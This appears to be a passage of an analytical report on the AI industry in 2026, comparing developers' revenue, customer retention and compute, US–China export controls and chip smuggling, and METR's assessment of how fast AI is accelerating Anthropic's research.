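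Sundar Pichai was more modest in July, when he said Google needed larger base models. Google can be somewhat patient because it also profits from its rival Anthropic, and may still get part of the money when a customer chooses Claude over Gemini. It owns part of Anthropic, resells its models and rents compute to it. By November, Anthropic had committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud.

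In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had the resources to build the necessary infrastructure and could bring new technology to billions of people through its products. Advertising pays for the infrastructure, so Meta can keep investing even if it sells few models. However, wealth and reach do not guarantee a good model, and Meta's releases that spring had disappointed many developers.

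In the same month, Zuckerberg was recruiting for a new laboratory and promised that it would have by far the most compute per researcher. A small team can rank first on this measure even if a competitor has more compute in total. It may still be the right measure for a researcher choosing an employer, since it affects how many experiments each person can run.

### The Chinese developers

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that keeping a model closed gives its developer only a temporary advantage, and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team and their accumulated experience. He said the company's problem was the American embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute to get the same result.

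Z.ai's position on chips differed from Liang's. When the United States put the company, then known as Zhipu, on a trade blacklist in January 2025, Zhipu said this would have no substantial effect on its business because it had mastered the core technology itself. Liang and Zhipu were dealing with the same American policy, but Zhipu had customers to reassure and would soon seek investors on the Hong Kong stock exchange, while Liang said he had no plans to raise money.

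Despite Liang's scepticism, DeepSeek launches its models much like the other Chinese companies, with favourable comparisons or low prices. Anyone can check a price, but a low one could mean either that the developer is efficient or that it is accepting a loss to win customers.

### Which advantages can be stated in months

A revenue gap can be converted into months in the same way as a gap in test scores. In 2025 OpenAI's revenue was $13.1 billion, 2.9 times Anthropic's $4.6 billion. Anthropic's revenue had grown nearly twelvefold in a year, and at that rate it would grow 2.9 times in about five months. It roughly did. Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months rose from $8.9 billion at the end of March 2026 to $19.7 billion at the end of June, passing OpenAI's 2025 total during the second quarter. OpenAI was growing too, so these figures do not show when, or whether, Anthropic overtook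 it in total revenue.

Automated research affects the speed of progress, so it changes a lead over time. A developer that advances 25% faster than its rival gains three months of the rival's progress each year. Anthropic's figure of eight times as much code can't be used in this calculation because nobody knows how much faster the models improve as a result.

| Advantage | Developers that claim it | Can it be stated in months? |
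|---|---|---|
| Model quality | All | Yes, for released models |
| Revenue | Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes, as long as growth rates hold |
| Compute | Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | Only as the time a rival would need to build or rent as much |
| Users and distribution | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Rarely, since a rival may never win the same users |
| Automated research | Anthropic | Only if its effect on the speed of progress is known |
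| Proprietary data | SpaceXAI | Only if a rival can collect similar data |
| Talent | Meta, DeepSeek, Anthropic | No, and it can leave at any time |
| Trust | Anthropic | No |

### Whether customers stay

A lead in revenue is worth more if customers cannot easily leave, and business customers have been trying to make sure that they can. Technology departments were avoiding long commitments in the spring of 2026, and executives at several Wall Street banks told Axios that they wanted to offer their employees a choice of models. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quoted the head of one company that buys AI services, who said the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential" and growing. According to a consultant, another business had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO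 Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* found that some organisations had cut back on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because of the cost.

These are anecdotes, but Anthropic's prospectus supports them. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that customers who pay for what they use supplied 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and that much of the company's revenue comes without any long-term commitment. Anthropic's own commitments are much longer. It has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Some of these contracts require payment even for capacity Anthropic does not use, so it would still owe that money if its customers left.

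So far, Anthropic's existing customers have spent far more each year. The company reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much in total, even accounting for those who left. Overall revenue in the third quarter was about twelve times what it was a year earlier. If both figures cover the same period, nearly three quarters of the revenue came from customers Anthropic already had.

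The retention figure is strong evidence that customers do not switch at the first opportunity. It does not show that they are loyal to one developer, because a bank that offers its staff three models can increase its spending on all three. The figure also covers a year in which demand for AI rose steeply, and customers may become choosier when their budgets stop growing.

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 hint at how fast a weaker product affects sales. Its revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second, but by only 47%, or more than $5 billion, from the second to the third. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when users disliked several of Anthropic's models and GPT-6 Astra impressed them. He also mentions customers' concerns about Anthropic's data retention and claims that demand is seasonal. Any company would find it hard to keep growing by 144% a quarter,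 so the slowdown alone does not show that customers left.

Anthropic also depends heavily on a few large customers and on two companies that sell its models. Two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025, according to *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026). No customer exceeded 10% in the first nine months of 2026, though the five largest together supplied about a quarter. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts the share of revenue from customers outside the top five at 79% for the third quarter, so dependence on large customers is falling. Anthropic's dependence on Amazon and Google has not fallen, since they handled 47% of its sales in 2025 and 48% in the first nine months of 2026. Both can offer the same customers another developer's models.

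### Reasons to overstate or understate a lead

A developer that looks like the leader can more easily raise money to buy chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) argued that whichever of the two companies listed first would gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and staff. When advisers offered OpenAI a choice between listing in 2026 at a valuation below $1 trillion and waiting until 2027, Altman reportedly refused to lower the target, according to PitchBook.

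In his November essay, Amodei wrote that "at many points" in six years Anthropic had given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". This looks overstated, because for most of those years Anthropic had no commercial lead over its largest rival, OpenAI, whose revenue was still almost three times as high in 2025. Amodei may have meant a lead in one market, such as coding tools, or over smaller competitors, but he didn't say so. The essay is about legislation, but it appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and prospective investors could read it too. Zuckerberg's promise about compute per researcher plays a similar role for recruits, who can't inspect a laboratory's chips before they join.

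A company that wants help from a government has an incentive to describe its advantage as small. In its March 2025 advice to the White House on AI policy, OpenAI wrote of the United States that "our lead is not wide and is narrowing". In the same submission it asked for freedom to train models on copyrighted material and for relief from state laws. Anthropic followed the same pattern in its answers to Congress about DeepSeek, where it called for tighter export controls. Liang's remark that his company lacked chips and needed four times the compute could also support a case for public help, although he was speaking to a journalist and did not ask for any.

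These statements may still be accurate. DeepSeek had just released a strong model when OpenAI wrote to the White House. But in that letter OpenAI was describing the country's narrow lead, which supported the case for favourable rules. A year later, when it was giving investors reasons to buy shares, it described its own position and cited 900 million weekly users.

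## Access to compute

The United States is further ahead of China in hardware than in models. The best Chinese models trail American ones by months, but by most estimates the United States has six to eleven times as much computing power for AI. The importance of this advantage depends on how well developers can turn extra chips into better models.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, calls the contest for AI leadership "in large part a race for compute". Other developers reason similarly. For more than a decade, models have become more capable mostly because developers trained them with more compute. The relationship between compute and capability follows regular patterns, called scaling laws, that let developers predict roughly what a larger training run will achieve. Progress along these patterns is expensive because each further step takes a multiple of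 the earlier compute. Better methods can reduce the compute needed, but researchers find them by running experiments, which also require compute.

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors in AI, planned to spend $53 billion over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, or about a ninth of the average for the four American companies.

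### How a developer divides its chips

At any moment a developer has a fixed amount of compute, which it has to divide:

total compute = serving customers + capability research + safety research

Capability research here includes large training runs and the experiments that prepare for them. Some work counts as both capability and safety research, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is safer and easier to sell. The split between the two, which developers rarely publish, therefore depends partly on how a company classifies its work.

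A hypothetical developer uses 60 of its 100 units of compute for customers, 35 for capability research and 5 for safety research. If customer demand rises by 5%, the developer needs three more units to serve it. Taking them from capability research shrinks that work by 9%, while taking them from safety research shrinks it by 60%. A busy month can easily wipe out a budget this small, but protecting it would mean reserving only 5% of the developer's compute.

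Chips are less interchangeable than the equation implies. A large training run needs thousands of chips working in sync over very fast connections, while smaller groups of older chips can handle customers' queries. Customer demand also falls at night, so a developer can use the idle chips for experiments. DeepSeek charges double at busy hours, which encourages customers to leave more daytime capacity free.

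Popular products use a lot of compute. Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), an account of a visit by American AI specialists to 14 Chinese laboratories, estimates that more than half of China's compute goes to serving users. It also reports that Chinese usage reached about 9 quadrillion tokens in February 2026, more than twice the volume of the main Western suppliers. China therefore used more of its smaller supply of compute on customers, which left less for building the next model.

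### Shortages in the United States

American developers can legally buy the best chips, but they run short too. In the third quarter, for example, Anthropic rented compute at short notice and paid high prices for it. A developer can avoid such prices by signing multi-year contracts, but it then has to forecast its demand years ahead, and it pays for idle chips if it guesses too high.

Even developers with enough money have to wait for chips, because only a few factories can make them. Google and Amazon are increasing production of their own AI chips, called TPUs and Trainium, to meet demand from American developers. This makes the developers less dependent on Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, but not on TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes the most advanced chips for all three companies. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory placed next to the processor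 to supply it with data quickly. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, so Google and Amazon compete with Nvidia for the same supply.

Electricity is the one input of which China has far more than the United States. Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020 and the United States roughly 200. China has 39 nuclear plants under construction and the United States has none. The capacity totals exaggerate the difference somewhat, because much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which usually produce well below their maximum, while data centres run day and night. But it is hard to dispute Wang's conclusion that American data centres may lack power and Chinese ones will not. American developers also face local opposition. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*,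 published in December 2026, mentions a growing backlash against data-centre construction as part of the background to the November 2026 congressional elections.

### What the ratios count

Wang wrote that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute capacity, but did not explain how he arrived at the number. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, put the national advantage at about nine to one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compared companies instead of countries. Its report *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (December 2026) estimated that the five largest American developers would have about ten times as much compute as the five largest Chinese ones at the end of 2026.

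Parrack also compared a single leading American developer with a Chinese counterpart and found that the American one had only about 3.5 times as much compute. If the top five American developers together have ten times as much as the top five Chinese ones, the averages also differ tenfold, so Parrack must have chosen a Chinese company with more compute than average or counted its compute differently.

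| Source | What it counts | United States to China |
|---|---|---|
| Everlyn and colleagues | Electrical capacity of data centres | 2.3 to 1 |
| Parrack | One leading developer on each side | 3.5 to 1 |
| Brookings and Stan | Spending by large technology companies | 4.7 to 1 |
| Rhodium Group | Compute in the United States and all compute available to Chinese firms, 2027 | 6 to 1 |
| Freedom Frequency (Wang) | Compute capacity, method not given | 7 to 1 |
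| Huxiu | AI compute that can be put to use | 8 to 1 |
| Parrack | National AI compute | 9 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | Five largest developers on each side, end of 2026 | 10 to 1 |
| Anthropic | Compute available to each country's AI sector if the United States tightens its controls | 11 to 1 |

The lowest ratio comes from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which counted 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States and over 24 in China. Many of those data centres have little to do with AI, and older chips do less computing per gigawatt. If Parrack's ratio of nine to one is also right, an average American gigawatt delivers nearly four times as much AI computing as a Chinese one. Even the capacity count is uncertain, because published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

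The spending ratio compares the four American companies' $650 billion with the $139 billion that Stan (2026), in *China's AI financing gap*, reported for China's technology giants. Each year's spending adds to the compute a country already has, so a country can outspend another five to one in a year and have nine times as much compute installed.

Rhodium Group's ratio is the most useful for judging export controls because it includes chips that Chinese firms use outside China. But a chip in Virginia that a Chinese company rents would count on both sides of the ratio.

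### How renting abroad helps ByteDance

A Chinese developer can train a model on chips outside China by sending the data and instructions to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and downloading the finished weights. American law long controlled the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Anthropic cited a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models this way, on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 an American agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, after Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

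Suppose that an American developer has 700,000 chips and ByteDance has 100,000 equally powerful ones in China, a ratio of seven to one. If ByteDance rents another 100,000 in Malaysia, the ratio falls to 3.5 to one, although a count of the chips inside China has not changed. (These numbers are invented too.)

ByteDance can also train new models on better chips abroad while using the weaker chips available in China to serve many of the 345 million monthly users of its chatbot, Doubao. Its advertising income helps pay to rent the chips abroad. A startup could in principle do the same but would find it harder to afford, so a national ratio is a poor guide to any one Chinese company's position.

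### Converting compute into speed

A developer with twice as many chips does not do research twice as fast. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, others turn out to duplicate each other, and people need time to decide what to try next. A simple formula allows for these diminishing returns:

relative research speed = (ratio of compute)^ε

The exponent ε measures how strongly speed depends on compute. Doubling compute doubles speed when ε = 1 and has no effect when ε = 0.

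Parrack estimated that a 3.5-fold advantage "may amount to something like 1.9x faster research", because research can be split into parallel tasks only imperfectly. At ε = 0.5, the formula takes the square root of 3.5, which is 1.87. Parrack's figure is therefore consistent with an exponent of about a half, and any value between 0.49 and 0.53 would round to the same answer. Other exponents give quite different results:

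| ε | Research speed with 3.5 times the compute | Growth in the rival's backward lag each year | Compute needed to be twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 3.8 months | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 5.6 months | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times | 7.0 months | 2.7 times |

The third column is calculated from the speed. If the leader is 1.87 times as fast, the rival takes a year to achieve what the leader achieved in 6.4 months, so it falls another 5.6 months behind.

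The measured lag between American and Chinese models averaged about seven months from 2023 to 2025 and was about five months for the record-setting Chinese models of 2026. If Parrack's ratio and exponent had held throughout, the lag would have grown by roughly half a year every year. Either Chinese developers have had more compute than the ratio implies, or they have gained from something not in the formula, such as distillation.

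Chinese laboratories may also get more out of each chip. The visitors in Huxiu's account expected a country with an eighth of the compute to be more than two years behind, but found a lag of six to eight months. They concluded that Chinese laboratories get four to seven times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as scaling laws would predict. This estimate attributes to efficiency whatever the amount of compute does not explain, so distillation and uncounted foreign chips would both inflate it. Some of the efficiency is real, however. DeepSeek developed a technique that eliminates 93% of a large part of the memory a model needs while answering, and other Chinese developers adopted it within a year.

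Such sharing is also a reason not to use the national ratio in the formula. At ε = 0.5, a nine-to-one advantage would make American research three times as fast, but only if the American developers pooled their chips and results. In practice, they keep their best methods secret and repeat one another's experiments.

Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI models do more of the research. When human researchers are scarce, extra chips may sit unused until someone has an idea to test. When models do the research, extra chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments, which would raise ε. Serving customers doesn't require turning compute into research, so nine times the compute can run about nine times as many copies of the same model.

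### The export rules in force

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. It has still licensed exports of the H200, one of Nvidia's older AI chips. On 19 November 2026 a new rule also limited remote access. The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work, according to Rhodium Group.

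The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows it will provide a significant amount of compute to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, puts the threshold for a significant amount at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 2022, far too few to train a frontier model. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading the chips over several sites, because linked data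 centres count as one.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is an American company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes these five countries as having an unusually high risk of diversion. It also repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced.

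The licence requirement for data centres does not apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as the software that chooses videos on TikTok. ByteDance can therefore keep using foreign chips for that purpose, but inspectors would have to check what the chips are used for. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), Chinese companies may also still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

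### Evidence of smuggling

Nanos and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is about 6% of the 24 gigawatts of Chinese data-centre capacity the firm counts, but the smuggled chips are among the most powerful in the country, and much of the other capacity is not used for AI.

In public trade statistics, China records 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Taiwan lists the country to which it ships the goods, while China lists the country where they were made. A Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures for imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's figures for exports to China. The gap proves that servers reach China through other countries, but it doesn't prove that anyone broke the law, since ordinary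 servers take the same route legally.

The prices are stronger evidence. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, about the price of a server with eight advanced AI chips and far more than an ordinary server. The average rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the trade is worth at least $11 billion for the year. They call the public figures "infallible", which is too strong, because some of the expensive servers could contain chips that the American government had licensed. Another reason for caution is that SemiAnalysis sells data on this subject. The estimate has some support from a criminal case in which federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

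In November the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, became a political scandal. Leaks revealed a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Rhodium Group cites press reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation after a call from Nvidia's chief lawyer. Nvidia's board asked Jensen Huang to resign and reinstated him 11 days later. The board said it had heard from senior levels of the government, according to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a Fortune commentary. Jensen Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws and that he had not believed Alice Huang was a spy. The Commerce Department has since put Megaspeed and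 six other Southeast Asian companies on a trade blacklist.

### The dispute over controls

Anthropic wants tighter controls. It argues that Chinese developers have the talent, data and electricity to match American ones, but lack the chips and the money to pay for them. Anthropic believes China cannot soon make enough chips of its own because the country has no access to the most advanced chip-making machines and cannot produce high-bandwidth memory in quantity. It cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which forecast that Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

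Huawei's output could still grow under this forecast. If Nvidia's output tripled, Huawei's could grow by half and still fall to 2% of Nvidia's. The comparison leaves out China's other chip makers and the chips that Google and Amazon design. Still, the ratio of 25 to one in new chips is far higher than the seven or nine to one in available compute. Much of the difference is probably due to American chips that Chinese companies bought before the controls, bought under licence, rented or smuggled.

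Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" but also describes Chinese models as only a little behind. It attributes the small gap to smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation, and believes that closing these routes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The November rule will help to test that belief. If Chinese developers lose most of their rented chips and the lag is still five months at the end of 2027, compute will have mattered less than Anthropic says.

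Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and has argued against tighter controls. According to Rhodium Group, Huang argues that restrictions push China to become self-reliant sooner, while sales keep it dependent on American technology. He also sees automated AI research as a normal step in the field's development, not a deadline by which the United States must have the largest possible lead. Huxiu's account makes a related argument from the Chinese side, comparing China's laboratories to Toyota, which learned to build cars efficiently because it was short of resources. Anthropic replies that better methods multiply the value of compute but cannot replace it, so a company with more chips gains more from the same discovery.

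Nvidia and Anthropic, both American companies, have a commercial interest in the controls. Nvidia loses sales under them, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that charge much less.

Chinese developers say they are limited by both chips and money. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek blamed chips alone, but by November 2026 Stan was quoting him as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, the China analyst Kyle Chan named both export controls and limited capital, especially for startups. The two limits are connected, because a company that cannot buy chips openly has to pay middlemen for them or rent them. Even if the controls were lifted, Chinese startups would have smaller budgets than their American competitors. According to Stan, the revenue of China's AI laboratories is less than 8% of the $139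 billion that the country's technology giants are spending. That is at most about $11 billion, less than Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Rhodium Group estimated how the ratio of American to Chinese compute would develop under two policies. In one, the United States lets Chinese companies rent compute from American cloud providers. In the other, it enforces the limits on smuggling and remote access and also withdraws the H200 licences. The results for 2030 depend heavily on how many chips China makes itself:

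| American policy | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If American policy has no effect on Chinese chip making, strict enforcement leaves the United States with a larger advantage whether Chinese output grows slowly or fast. Huang argues that strict enforcement itself makes Chinese output grow fast. If he is right, the choice is between slow growth with rental and fast growth with enforcement. Both give the United States a five-to-one advantage, so by 2030 it would have given up the revenue without gaining a larger lead.

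The United States would still have gained in the meantime. Rhodium Group expects strict enforcement to double the ratio in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. By the formula for research speed, this would make American research 41% faster relative to Chinese research at ε = 0.5, 23% faster at ε = 0.3 and 62% faster at ε = 0.7. Those years matter most to those who, like Anthropic, expect automated research soon, and less to Huang, who expects gradual development.

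The evidence that export controls speed up Chinese chip making is weak. China began its large chip subsidy programmes years before the American restrictions, and Wang notes that Beijing limits purchases of Nvidia chips so that Chinese developers will buy domestic ones. A government that limits these purchases is unlikely to abandon its own chip industry because Nvidia is allowed to sell more.

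## Why a lead grows or closes

A developer that is ahead can use its best model to help build the next one. If that speeds up its research, a small lead could grow by itself. Followers can speed up too, because much of what a leader discovers eventually reaches them through its papers, products, former employees or, occasionally, stolen files.

### How a lead could compound

Automated AI research works as a loop, which Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Each step can weaken. A model may write code quickly but choose poor experiments, and a shortage of chips may delay tests of good ideas. Researchers also find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work.

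The loop alone does not lengthen a lead in months. Suppose two developers have equal chips and staff, and each one's research speed depends only on how capable its best model is:

rate of improvement = f(capability)

If the leader is two months ahead, the follower will have an equally good model in two months and will then do research as fast as the leader does now. The follower stays two months behind however fast progress becomes, but the gap in capability grows as progress speeds up, because more progress is made in each two-month period.

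A lead measured in months grows only if the leader advances from a given level faster than the follower does when it later reaches that level. Extra chips would allow that, and a lead can help pay for chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes this as a flywheel, in which better models bring in revenue and revenue buys compute. He puts OpenAI's revenue growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten times. Anthropic makes a similar argument about countries and expects compute and better methods to reinforce each other more strongly as models do more of the research. A developer could also increase its lead by reserving its best model for its own researchers.

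### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about this loop comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. According to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR relies on donations and takes no payment from developers, although they give it free use of their models.

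According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews. The team reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, headcount and employees' use of AI. METR's own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measurements from the main phases of training, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor was given a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

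METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate concerns capability on well-specified tasks with gradable results, so the models' usefulness in messier work may not be growing twice as fast. The team was not unanimous, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

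The part of the evidence that the public can see is mostly a benchmark score called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The results depend a good deal on how METR analysed the scores:

| Analysis of AECI scores since October 2025 | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
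| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Much of the wider range comes from assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the tasks, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR suggested that the drop to 1.4 may have occurred because AECI understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

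METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed, which would mean that AI alone had raised the rate to about 1.8 times the old one. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

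Doubling overall progress requires far more than double the research labour, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is on METR's staff but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each supplied half of the old progress and compute keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
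2. Finding methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, research speed rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of two to three, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace for several months therefore takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since people voted with emoji reactions and may have been judging the tasks where the model helps most.

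METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers cannot see key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast methods are improving, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it splits its compute between capability and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

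Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders can examine the benchmark trend but have to trust METR on the 80% figure. If the stated reason is sincere, Anthropic believes disclosing a few pages of text could shrink its lead.

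### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November based on expected progress, not on what its current models had done.

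A day earlier, the company had published a technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) argues that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected path.

In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the same document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the factor-of-2 threshold. The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Anthropic announced the threshold while preparing to sell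 shares, and fast progress attracts investors, but METR, which had no shares to sell, arrived at about the same rate.

Other developers use their models in the same way. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, and that Sol carried out the later training phases of a smaller model, Luna, by itself from a fairly vague instruction. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) puts all three GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. If every frontier developer automates its research to a similar extent, the whole field speeds up and no developer gains on the others.

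### Evidence against a runaway lead

The acceleration METR measured in Anthropic's models may partly reflect the company catching up with OpenAI. In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but a similar one in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have mastered large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

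dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a single jump with the arrival of the Mythos models, followed by a rate 1.63 times the old one, also fits well. Mowshowitz replies to such readings that the unreleased models rule out a jump with no later acceleration, which dprkay accepts. Independent data are less clear. The Institute for Progress (IFP) notes that Epoch's own scores showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A METR update on public models, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warns that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

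AI agents have done badly in some tests of research ability. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes experiments by CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, in which AI agents worked on research questions and the original human authors graded and rejected the agents' papers. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved software tasks that no earlier public model had solved, but it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

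Models do much better when they have a clear score to raise. According to IFP, Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a similar amount of time.

These failures are compatible with METR's estimate, because a model can speed up research without having the ideas. One Anthropic researcher told METR that some experiments never used to get done because coding up a single idea could take two days, and that people now tested many more ideas. But the gain from faster coding is limited. In a discussion of Kwa's attempt to estimate researchers' speed from Anthropic's code output, one reader considered people who spend half their time coding. If every experiment also needs a fixed amount of other work, instant coding would at most double what they finish. To go beyond that, models would have to choose the experiments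 themselves, which takes the kind of judgement that Mythos 5 lacked in METR's June test.

### How followers catch up

A follower can read what the leader publishes. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Developers have since become more secretive, but competitors can still learn from a product alone that an approach works. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024 and kept the training method secret. DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days later and published its own method, which American developers were then free to use.

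Open-weight models save a follower even more work. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had a design very close to that of DeepSeek's V3. A company with enough chips can also adapt a finished model, so it need not trail the best open-weight model, which was three or four months behind the public frontier in recent estimates. But the company still has to learn how to train the next model.

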